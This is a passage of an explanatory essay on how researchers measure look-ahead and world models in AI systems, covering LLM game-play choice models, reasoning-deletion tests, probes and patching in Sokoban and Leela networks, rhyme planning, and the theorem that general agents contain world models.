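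The no-tree model ignores the written reasoning and scores every legal move by the heuristic alone, so it prefers C.

To allow for inconsistent choices, each choice model turns its values into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

| Choice model | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −2 | 1 | – | 5% | 95% | – |
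| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 38% | 62% | – |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | – | 73% | 27% | – |
| No-tree | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

If the language model plays A, that move favours the myopic model, which gave A a 73 per cent chance. One move is weak evidence, but the record contains hundreds for most of the language models. Chen and colleagues fitted the heuristic's weights separately for each choice model, so that each matched the moves as closely as it could.

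The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The discount model's fitted γ was close to zero for every language model. In the human study, by contrast, adding search improved the predictions.

The tree-based models also predicted the choice better than the no-tree model did, so the list of moves in the text helps to predict it. The list helped most for language models that considered only a few moves, since a short list leaves fewer moves to choose from.

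Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general scoring rule, in case the original patterns favoured the myopic model. The myopic model was still the best fit for every language model, but for some of them γ was no longer near zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Chen and colleagues call these values small, but 0.44 gives later positions nearly half the weight. So at least one language model may have made some use of its deeper search.

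### Deleting the look-ahead

A choice model can predict moves well without showing what caused them. Written reasoning sometimes has little connection with the move that follows it. In a chess example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a language model discusses a king move and, vaguely, its rooks, then plays b2 to b3, which it never mentioned. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in small language models trained on noughts and crosses, whose internal activity differed between impossible and legal boards even though they played ordinary moves on both.

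Chen and colleagues tested for a causal connection by editing the reasoning of three language models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph with the first move it discussed and how many plies ahead its moves lay. The researchers deleted certain paragraphs, gave the edited reasoning back to the player, and made it choose again without further reasoning. They always deleted the final decision so that the player couldn't copy it. The table gives the percentage of turns on which each player changed its move.

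| Deleted text, besides the final decision | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that name only first moves | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that name only the opponent's replies | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Everything about the most-discussed rejected move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

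The first row shows that the reasoning about the chosen move affects the choice. Restoring the paragraphs about first moves removes most of that effect, and restoring the opponent's replies as well changes little more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the language models write out deep look-ahead but hardly use it.

This experiment shows that the players didn't need the deeper paragraphs at the moment they chose, but those paragraphs could have influenced them earlier. Suppose a language model works through five plies and then writes that its first move wins. The experiment would delete the search but keep that conclusion, because it names only a first move. The model could then repeat its choice by relying on the conclusion.

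The deeper paragraphs may also have agreed with the first impression in most positions. If a quick look favours A and a longer search confirms it, deleting the search won't change the move, even if the player would have switched to B had the search gone badly for A. A stronger experiment would use only positions in which the best-looking first move loses a few plies later. It could also run a revaluation test on the text by changing the deep paragraphs, instead of deleting them, so that a winning line became a losing one.

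*Thought Branches* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In decision-making tasks, it found that direct edits to written reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, in which the language model writes the rest of its reasoning again from a chosen point. Chen and colleagues' players had to answer immediately, so removing a paragraph could not change the reasoning that would have followed it.

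### Does a myopic fit mean no foresight?

The heuristic score already reflects some information about what happens next. Suppose the opponent has an open three-in-a-row, and the language model can block it or make an open three of its own. If an open three is worth 5 points and C is 3, the opponent's three counts for 15 when it is the opponent's turn. Making a three then scores 5 − 15 = −10, while blocking leaves neither side with a three and scores 0. The myopic model therefore blocks, which is the same move a player would choose after imagining the opponent completing the line.

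A player that looks two plies ahead for immediate wins may therefore appear myopic in this analysis. This seems relevant to the language models, because those that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. The myopic model's success shows that adding the deeper moves from the text, as the full-tree model does, makes the predictions worse. It doesn't show that language models ignore consequences, because the myopic model itself works like a one-step search with a learned value.

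The full-tree model may also describe poorly how any player would use these trees. The 140 traces that a person checked contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies to them, so most first moves had no reply. The full-tree model therefore had to compare positions in which the opponent had replied with positions in which it had not. A reply usually worsens the player's position, so moves examined closely in the text would tend to score lower than moves only mentioned. If language models examine most closely the moves they go on to play, the full-tree model would predict badly even for a player that used its look-ahead. The human search model has less of this problem because, when a reply lowers one move's score, it then examines the next most promising move.

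Chen and colleagues checked whether their method could tell the two choice models apart by simulating players that followed one or the other. The method identified both kinds of player correctly using the trees of 12 of the 13 language models. But this check covers only players that follow one of the two models exactly, and they acknowledge that language models may use some other rule, such as looking for obvious threats. They also suggest that ignoring distant positions might be sensible for a player that often makes mistakes when imagining them.

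The comparison with people is weak because the two figures were measured differently. The 1.78 plies come from what language models wrote down, while the 4 to 6 plies come from a model fitted to people's moves. The people's own reports also gave lower numbers, so the gap might have been much smaller if researchers had asked them to think aloud and counted the moves they named. Language models may also look ahead without writing anything, as Xu and colleagues found with the star-shaped graphs. Chen and colleagues cite *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* as evidence that people look only a short way ahead in a game that is new to them, so beginners may be the fairer comparison for language models that have had no practice.

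The results come from a single game and from language models released by the end of 2025. The 13 models that Chen and colleagues had to leave out included some of the strongest at the time, and newer ones may plan differently. No direct replication seems to have appeared yet, but some evidence from chess suggests that written look-ahead can help. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess puzzles, either with the solutions alone or with possible continuations written out first. Among the larger models, those that wrote out continuations were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, especially if the puzzle was hard. This doesn't show whether the deeper moves in those continuations caused the difference.

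A useful check would be to fit van Opheusden and colleagues' search model to the language models' moves alone, as was done for people. This would give a depth directly comparable with the human one. Each language model played 104 games, which should provide enough moves, and Chen and colleagues have published the game records. The method would also work for the 13 models whose full reasoning is unavailable, because it doesn't need written reasoning.

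## Looking for foresight inside neural networks

A system's moves and written reasoning can leave doubt about why it chose as it did. Researchers can also record the numbers that make up a neural network's internal activity as it makes a choice, then change them and run the network again. If the network chooses by looking ahead, some of this activity should contain information about future events, and changing that information should change what the network does.

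### Probes, baselines and interventions

Suppose a network plays new versions of the two-route maze, in which the third room on the right only sometimes holds the prize. In each of a thousand mazes, a researcher records the network's activity at the junction as a list of numbers and notes whether the third room held the prize. She trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this from the numbers. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. If the probe also predicts correctly in mazes it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about the third room.

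The map given to the network also contains that information, so the researcher trains a second probe on the map alone. If the first probe is right 95 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, the network has probably done some of the computation needed to find the prize. If both are right 95 per cent of the time, the probe may have done all of it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes another check, in which the researcher gives the probe arbitrary labels that it can learn only by memorising. A probe that does well on those is too powerful to reveal much about the network. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a low score is also weak evidence, because the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

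A probe can easily beat its baseline even if the network doesn't use what the probe found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes could reliably recover properties of language from models that had no way to use those properties in their task. Such a model is like the thermostat that displays its forecasts but doesn't use them. To test whether a network uses a property, the researcher needs to intervene on the network's activity. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the activity and measures how the model's performance changes. The researcher can also push the activity towards a different value, such as "no prize".

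It also matters which information the researcher changes. The learner with cached values always goes right in a familiar maze, so a probe could predict from its activity at the junction that it will be in the third room three steps later. Pushing the activity towards "left" would also make it go left. Both results would look like evidence of a plan, although the learner has none. A better intervention changes only what the activity represents about the third room. This is a revaluation test inside the network, and only a system that connects its first step with that room should respond.

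### A plan laid out on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed and intervened on a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves. The network has three layers with memory, and it runs the board through them three times before each move. In each layer, its activity has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

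Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square that would be useful to a planner. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the network goes on to do, so they let it play 3,000 levels and labelled the squares afterwards. They then trained linear probes to predict each label from the square's 32 numbers.

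Most squares have the label "never", so the score gives all five labels equal weight. The probes did far better than baseline probes given only the board. Adding the network's activity at the surrounding squares hardly improved them, which suggests that the network stores each fact at the square it concerns.

The predicted directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious route appears first, then a longer one replaces it because the first is blocked. These revisions are individual examples, but Bush and colleagues also measured the plan's improvement by making the network wait five steps before moving. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate during the wait. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must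 have come from the network's own processing.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then took the long route. The table gives the success rate in 200 levels of each kind, and the rate for random patterns of similar size.

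| Layer | Player's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the stored directions affect behaviour, but weaker evidence of planning, because Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" patterns at every step, which might have blocked the short route one square at a time. But in the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, as it would if the network had replanned.

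### Counting steps in a plan without times

The arrows show where the player will go and which way the boxes will move, but not when. Suppose one box needs four pushes to reach its target and another needs six. The last push of the six-push box is the tenth push from now if the player moves that box second, but the sixth if the player moves it first. The same ten arrows fit both orders. If two boxes will cross a square in different directions, the label covers only the first crossing. Because the arrows don't form an ordered list, we can't find the network's depth by looking for the last item.

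Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found some information about the order of moves in a separately trained network of the same design. Many of the network's channels, each of which holds one number for every square, represent movement in a particular direction. Some of these predict movements well up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict further ahead, until the end of the level. When two boxes will cross the same square, a long-term channel represents the second crossing until the first is over, and then a short-term channel represents it. The network thus distinguishes earlier moves from later ones, though it still has no numbered list of moves.

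Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds its plans. Connections between the channels extend a path one square at a time in the direction of movement, so they encode what a push does to a box. This amounts to part of a world model, learned without anyone designing it. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another route replace it. Stronger paths also suppress weaker ones. A problem at the far end of a path can therefore change what the network does now. When they erased the memory in the 59 channels that hold paths, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

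A researcher could use this mechanism to measure depth in steps. They could insert a negative value one push along the planned path, then two pushes along, and so on, to find the farthest insertion that still changes the first push. The result would depend on how long the network could compute and on the strength of the connections that extend its paths. After Taufeeque and colleagues made those connections 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on ten-by-ten boards could solve a forty-by-forty level.

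### How many moves ahead Leela looks

The Sokoban network can build its plan over several moves because it has a memory. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, must choose a move from the current position in a single pass through its 15 layers. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. It used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black captures it and White checkmates with a rook. The checkmate is the third ply, which the paper calls the third move.

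The probe predicted the square to which a piece would move on the third ply with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15 per cent accurate on an untrained copy of the network, and guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. The input alone therefore helps a little, but most of the probe's accuracy depends on what Leela learned.

To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the changed position, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square of the third ply had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct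 first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential square other than that one, the changed square and the square of the first ply had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting a single connection in it reduced a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. The first move therefore depends on information about a later one. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that Leela compares alternatives.

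*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to seven plies. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at the seventh ply they were only somewhat accurate, though still better than on an untrained network. Patching the square of the fifth ply affected the first move in most types of five-ply puzzle, but had almost no effect in some. So Leela's depth is at least three plies in many difficult positions and five in some, and there is weak evidence of seven.

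Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Patching the square of the third ply in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is better evidence of counterfactual depth than looking further ahead along a single line would be, because it suggests that the later part of one line affects Leela's choice between the two.

Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network's activity, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in these positions are usually obvious. Cruz acknowledges that Leela might be matching sophisticated patterns, in which case the squares of later moves would be parts of a familiar combination that it matches as a whole. He suggests testing Leela on positions unlike those in its training.

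Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output stage to the activity in earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, probing and patching showed much the same signs of look-ahead as in puzzles that Leela solved. Many of the winning moves were sacrifices, and the late layers tended to favour safer moves. When they steered the activity against that preference, Leela chose the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

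A behavioural test would count all 8,648 positions as failures of foresight, although the network contained information about later moves that had some effect on the first move. The behavioural result is more useful for predicting what Leela will play, but it would be a poor guide to what the network could do if further training or steering removed its preference for safety.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

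Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model could in principle choose each token without planning where the sentence is going. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Anthropic writes that its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

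The model already had candidates for the rhyme at the line break, before it wrote the first word of the new line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a word or concept, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. They intervened several words before the rhyme, so the early choice of rhyme must have influenced the line.

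Nainani and colleagues turned this idea into two criteria for planning. First, a feature must promote a future token. Second, suppressing the feature at that earlier point must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the future one, and remove the future token from the text. If a feature promotes a future token but matters only just before that token appears, the model is improvising.

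They gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, apparently by combining cues from the first line's sound and its theme of compulsion. Both models wrote acceptable rhymes, but only the larger one showed signs of choosing the rhyme in advance.

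Results for Gemma on short programming tasks were mixed. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which requires a "1" in the code because the programming language counts from 0. A feature for this "1" was active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed. In a less convincing example, a feature for the "2" in a formula was active in the model's first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. The first layer has done very little processing, so this may reflect a learned association rather than a plan.

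The criteria can also miss plans. A model might settle on "rabbit" as its rhyme but begin the line with "His" whichever rhyme it chose. It would then fail the second criterion at that point, because a different rhyme wouldn't change the next token. Nainani and colleagues leave some cases undecided, such as when the future token already appears in the prompt or the intervention produces nonsense.

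Several studies from 2026 suggest that larger models are more likely to plan their rhymes. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read rhyme information at the line break in larger models. This alone doesn't show that a model has chosen a word, because the first line has just ended and its sound is still in the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. But when the models received those new words without the intervention, they still produced the original rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, so the words had only partly prepared for the new rhyme.

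The evidence on small models conflicts. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that interventions at the line break did not redirect the rhyme in small open models, but the same interventions just before the rhyme did. It describes planning in these models as "not recovered", which is sensible because the plan could take a form that the features don't capture.

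### How far ahead models predict their own text

Unlike rhyming verse, most text doesn't give a model an obvious word to aim for. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two models as they wrote out their reasoning on 12 kinds of task. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a smaller model the team had trained on these tasks. The team trained probes to predict the next eight tokens, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. A token prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's five best guesses.

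For the smaller model, accuracy exceeded 50 per cent for the next two tokens and then generally declined. It stayed high for longer on regular tasks, such as checking whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times. The reasoning on these tasks repeats the same phrases, so a reader could predict much of it after a few lines. Accuracy for Qwen3-32B was much lower overall.

On the counting task, the probe could not predict the final answer until the model had counted the last digit. The probe's confidence in the correct answer then jumped from about 50 to 97 per cent. On general knowledge questions, early activity gave some indication of the answer, but the probe was less accurate than the model answering without reasoning.

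The probes could predict the length of the reasoning in the counting task, but that length was roughly proportional to the length of the question. This is another case where information from the input can look like a plan.

Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that language models have a myopic planning horizon. I think their results support the narrower conclusion that these models usually can't foresee the result of a multi-step calculation until they have written out the steps. This limits their ability to compare plans by outcome. But someone doing long division has a plan without knowing the answer in advance, and someone giving a talk may know the next point but not the next sentence. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so their earlier activity can't fully determine the later wording. The study relied on probes and didn't intervene on the predictions, so its failure to find long-range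 plans is weak evidence that there are none.

The horizon may also change as a model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random people in Britain. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 numbers. In general, a model's activity predicted the next numbers much better than distant ones. But predictions of the third number ahead improved as the sequence went on. The activity eventually accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in that number in one model and almost all of it in the other.

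They argue that human-written prompts leave a model uncertain what to plan for, and that its plan settles as it generates more text. A simpler explanation is that the sequences become repetitive because the models always chose the most probable token. If so, a probe given only the previous numbers might do just as well, so that baseline is essential. Each regression also used thousands of activity values to fit only 69 examples, so its accuracy needs checking on new sequences.

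In a second experiment, the models continued a list of 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average. When that average was 10, one model's first number averaged −1.9, and its later numbers moved towards 10. When it began from 64 numbers of its own, its first number averaged 9.4. This fits the idea that the model makes a false first step and later corrects it. But the other model's first numbers averaged 8.5 and 10.2 in the same two conditions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A horizon measured at the start of a response may therefore be misleading for some models, but these experiments don't show that the problem is general.

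### Do a model's own words count as consequences?

Counterfactual depth concerns the effects of actions, but a language model's next words are its actions, which is a reason to say that foreseeing them isn't foresight about the world. In the Sokoban study, the player's future steps are actions and the movements of the boxes are effects. Knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" is more like knowing the player's steps than knowing how the boxes will move. Someone reciting a familiar song also knows the next line without having considered the effects of singing it.

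On the other hand, text is part of the environment a language model acts in. Each word it writes becomes input for its later choices and limits how the sentence can continue. A badly chosen opening can make a good rhyme impossible, much as a bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, so whether the couplet rhymes is a real consequence of its opening. Text that instructs a computer can also have effects outside the text, as the failed sorting program shows.

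Both answers are reasonable because one concerns the text and the other concerns effects outside it. The rhyme study gives good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku could look ahead to the end of a line of verse, but it doesn't show that the model foresaw how a reader would react to the poem. An assessment should therefore state which of the two a depth figure applies to.

To find the second kind of foresight, a researcher would have to look for a prediction about something the model doesn't write. Suppose an agent is about to delete a file that another program needs. The researcher could probe the agent's internal activity for a prediction that the program will fail, and compare the result with that of a probe given only the conversation so far. She could then change that prediction without directly changing the activity for the delete command. If the agent keeps the file when its activity predicts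 a failure, and deletes it when its activity predicts no failure, the predicted effect is influencing its choice.

### Layers are not steps into the future

Researchers call a network deep when it has many layers, but layers are stages of computation in the present. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studied this kind of depth by skipping individual layers in language models working as agents and measuring how much the later processing changed. Early in a task, skipping a layer usually had limited effects, but by the fourth turn, the effects extended across much of the network. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more of their layers as a task becomes more complex.

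This measures how much processing an agent uses, but not how far ahead it looks. By the fourth turn, the agent has more text to read and more earlier results to keep track of. It might need all its layers to understand an error message while considering nothing beyond its next command.

A network's layers don't correspond to successive moves. In one chess puzzle, Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's preferred move changed across its layers from a queen move to captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. This looks like a series of increasingly sophisticated rules of thumb rather than a search that goes one ply deeper with each layer. The Sokoban network performs only nine layer computations before each move, yet it plans more than ten steps ahead because its memory carries unfinished plans over to the next move.

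The number of layers can limit how many dependent calculations a network completes in one pass. This may help explain why language models solved much longer star-shaped graphs when they could write out the path. But a network with enough layers to simulate ten steps might use them for something else, so the layer count can't show that it looks ten steps ahead.

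## Inferring a world model from success at long goals

Outside testers often can't probe or intervene on a system's internal activity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour alone can sometimes reveal a world model. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals with many parts, a tester can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

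The idea that success requires a model predates the 2025 theorem. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that a rule giving the same response in every situation could count as a model under that theorem. The timer that switches the boiler on at five every morning would then have a model of the house. A closer forerunner is *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it copes with enough different changes to its environment. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals.

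### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, whose effects may be uncertain but have fixed probabilities. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so no action can permanently cut the agent off from a state. This last assumption excludes Sokoban, where a player can't undo a bad push, and many other situations in which foresight matters most.

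A goal consists of one or more lists of parts, and the agent succeeds by completing any one list in order. Each part is a state or an action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal depth is the number of parts in the longest list.

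The agent may do worse than the best possible agent, within a limit set by its failure rate, δ. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem requires this level of success on every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small set of them. It applies to any agent that meets this requirement and doesn't choose at random, whatever its design or training.

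### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a delivery robot uses an unreliable lift, which comes 70 per cent of the time when the robot presses the button. A tester can find the probability implied by the robot's choices as follows:

1. The tester picks a state (standing at the lift), an action (pressing the button), an outcome (the lift comes) and a number of tries, such as ten.
2. The tester offers the robot two goals and lets it achieve either. For the first, it must begin with a press, then make ten tries at the lift, with the lift coming at most k times. For the second, it must begin with a different action, such as a beep, then make ten tries with the lift coming more than k times.
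3. The tester notes the robot's first action, which shows which goal it has chosen. The robot doesn't need to carry out the rest.
4. The tester raises k until the robot first chooses "at most k", then divides that k by ten.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
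| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

A robot that always makes the better choice switches at seven, so the estimate is 0.7. With ten tries the estimate is always a multiple of one tenth, so a true probability of 0.73 would also give an estimate of 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at six, seven or eight, because it may take any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The tester recovers a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

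If the robot is wrong about the lift but chooses consistently with its beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. A robot that believed the lift came 90 per cent of the time would switch at nine.

### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here P is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, P̂ is the estimate, and n is the goal depth. Each try adds two parts to the goal (the press and its outcome), and the opening action adds one, so a goal with ten tries has depth 21.

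For the lift, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has a model error of at most 0.22 at a goal depth of 11 and at most 0.07 at a depth of 101. An agent that is competent at deeper goals must therefore have a more accurate model. This holds even for agents that usually fail. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 1,001.

The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. The agent could treat that outcome as impossible and still be within the bound, so competence at long goals doesn't show that an agent foresees unlikely disasters.

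### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The formula gives no bound when n is 1, because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no formula can give a bound for a myopic agent, even one that is perfect at every goal it must achieve at the next step.

Suppose the robot wants the lift to come at the next step, and it presses the button instead of beeping. That choice is right if pressing works 70 per cent of the time and beeping 10 per cent, but also if the figures are 99 and 98 per cent, or 2 and 1 per cent. The robot needs to know only which action is more likely to work. The question about ten tries reveals more because both goals depend on the same action, so the robot chooses between them by comparing that action's probability of working with a threshold that the tester controls.

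A myopic agent can therefore succeed without a world model. It may still have one, but its choices won't reveal the probabilities.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training.

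They used a simpler question, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. For the lift, ten successes in a row have a 2.8 per cent chance, two failures in a row 9 per cent, and three failures 2.7 per cent. A well-informed robot would therefore choose ten successes over three failures, but not over two. As before, the point at which the robot switches reveals the approximate probability. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

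| Greatest goal depth in the questions | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions helped little beyond a depth of 50, because they can't reveal more accurate knowledge than the agent has. More training helped much more. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. A frequency estimate from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03 when the true probability is 0.2, so the extraction seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents could have learned.

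Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. Even so, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents became competent at deeper goals. The experiment's main weakness is that the agents had explicit world models and planned with them. The extraction used only their choices, so the results show the procedure works, but the experiment didn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

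### Weaker assumptions

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that choose partly at random and whose failure rate only has to be low on average. This result fits the experiment better because an agent can fail at some goals and still have a low average failure rate.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would always do at least half as well as the best agent, yet we could infer nothing about the lift from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals offering only two lists are enough, and that with these goals the error shrinks faster as depth increases.

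In his extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe, only the agent's first choice requires reasoning. After that, it can achieve the test goals by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the lift often enough. It can even achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized. He also notes that it does fail if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, because in a world where everything looks the same, an agent could then succeed without knowing any of the probabilities.

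Nayebi studies what an agent must remember when it can observe only part of its environment. If a grinding noise means that the lift will probably fail, a robot that predicts well must remember the noise after it has stopped. Nayebi proves that an agent that succeeds at enough predictions of this kind must keep such distinctions in memory.

Nayebi also shows which kind of counterfactual the recovered model covers. The model gives the probability that the lift would come if the robot pressed the button now, which is a counterfactual in Friston's sense because it hasn't happened yet. The model doesn't settle whether the lift *would have* come if the robot had pressed a minute earlier. The lift would not have come if the motor was dead, but it might have if the button has a loose contact, and both explanations can fit the same 70 per cent success rate. The recovered model therefore has the right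 kind of information for looking ahead, but not enough for every judgement about the past.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that real agents are equally competent across all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses actions using only its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get deeper. This weakens the original theorem less than it seems to, because such an agent can't remember which parts of a goal it has already achieved. If its goal were to press the button on one visit to the lift and beep on the next, it would do the same thing on both visits.

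Their practical proposal, which is more useful, is to test single transitions on which a whole task may depend, such as submitting a checkout form. An agent can then earn a certificate for that step even if it knows little about the rest of the website. For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, their error bound is about 0.08 at a depth of 10 and 0.03 at 100. But the tester has to know the true probability beforehand, so the method can only check an agent's knowledge, not reveal how an unfamiliar environment works.

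### Containing a model and using it

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates environments for agents, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that a policy contains the information in a world model, but they warn against concluding that the agent uses that information to plan.

Suppose an engineer works out the better choice for each value of k and stores the answers in the robot. The robot will switch at seven and the tester will recover 0.7, even though the robot only looks up an answer. The engineer did the predicting, as the installer did for the timer. A learner with cached values could acquire the same answers through practice.

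No agent could store an answer for every deep goal, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth. An agent that succeeds at a wide range of new goals is therefore probably calculating its answers, but it may not be simulating anything. For example, the robot could answer the questions about the lift by storing the number 0.7, multiplying it by ten and comparing the result with k.

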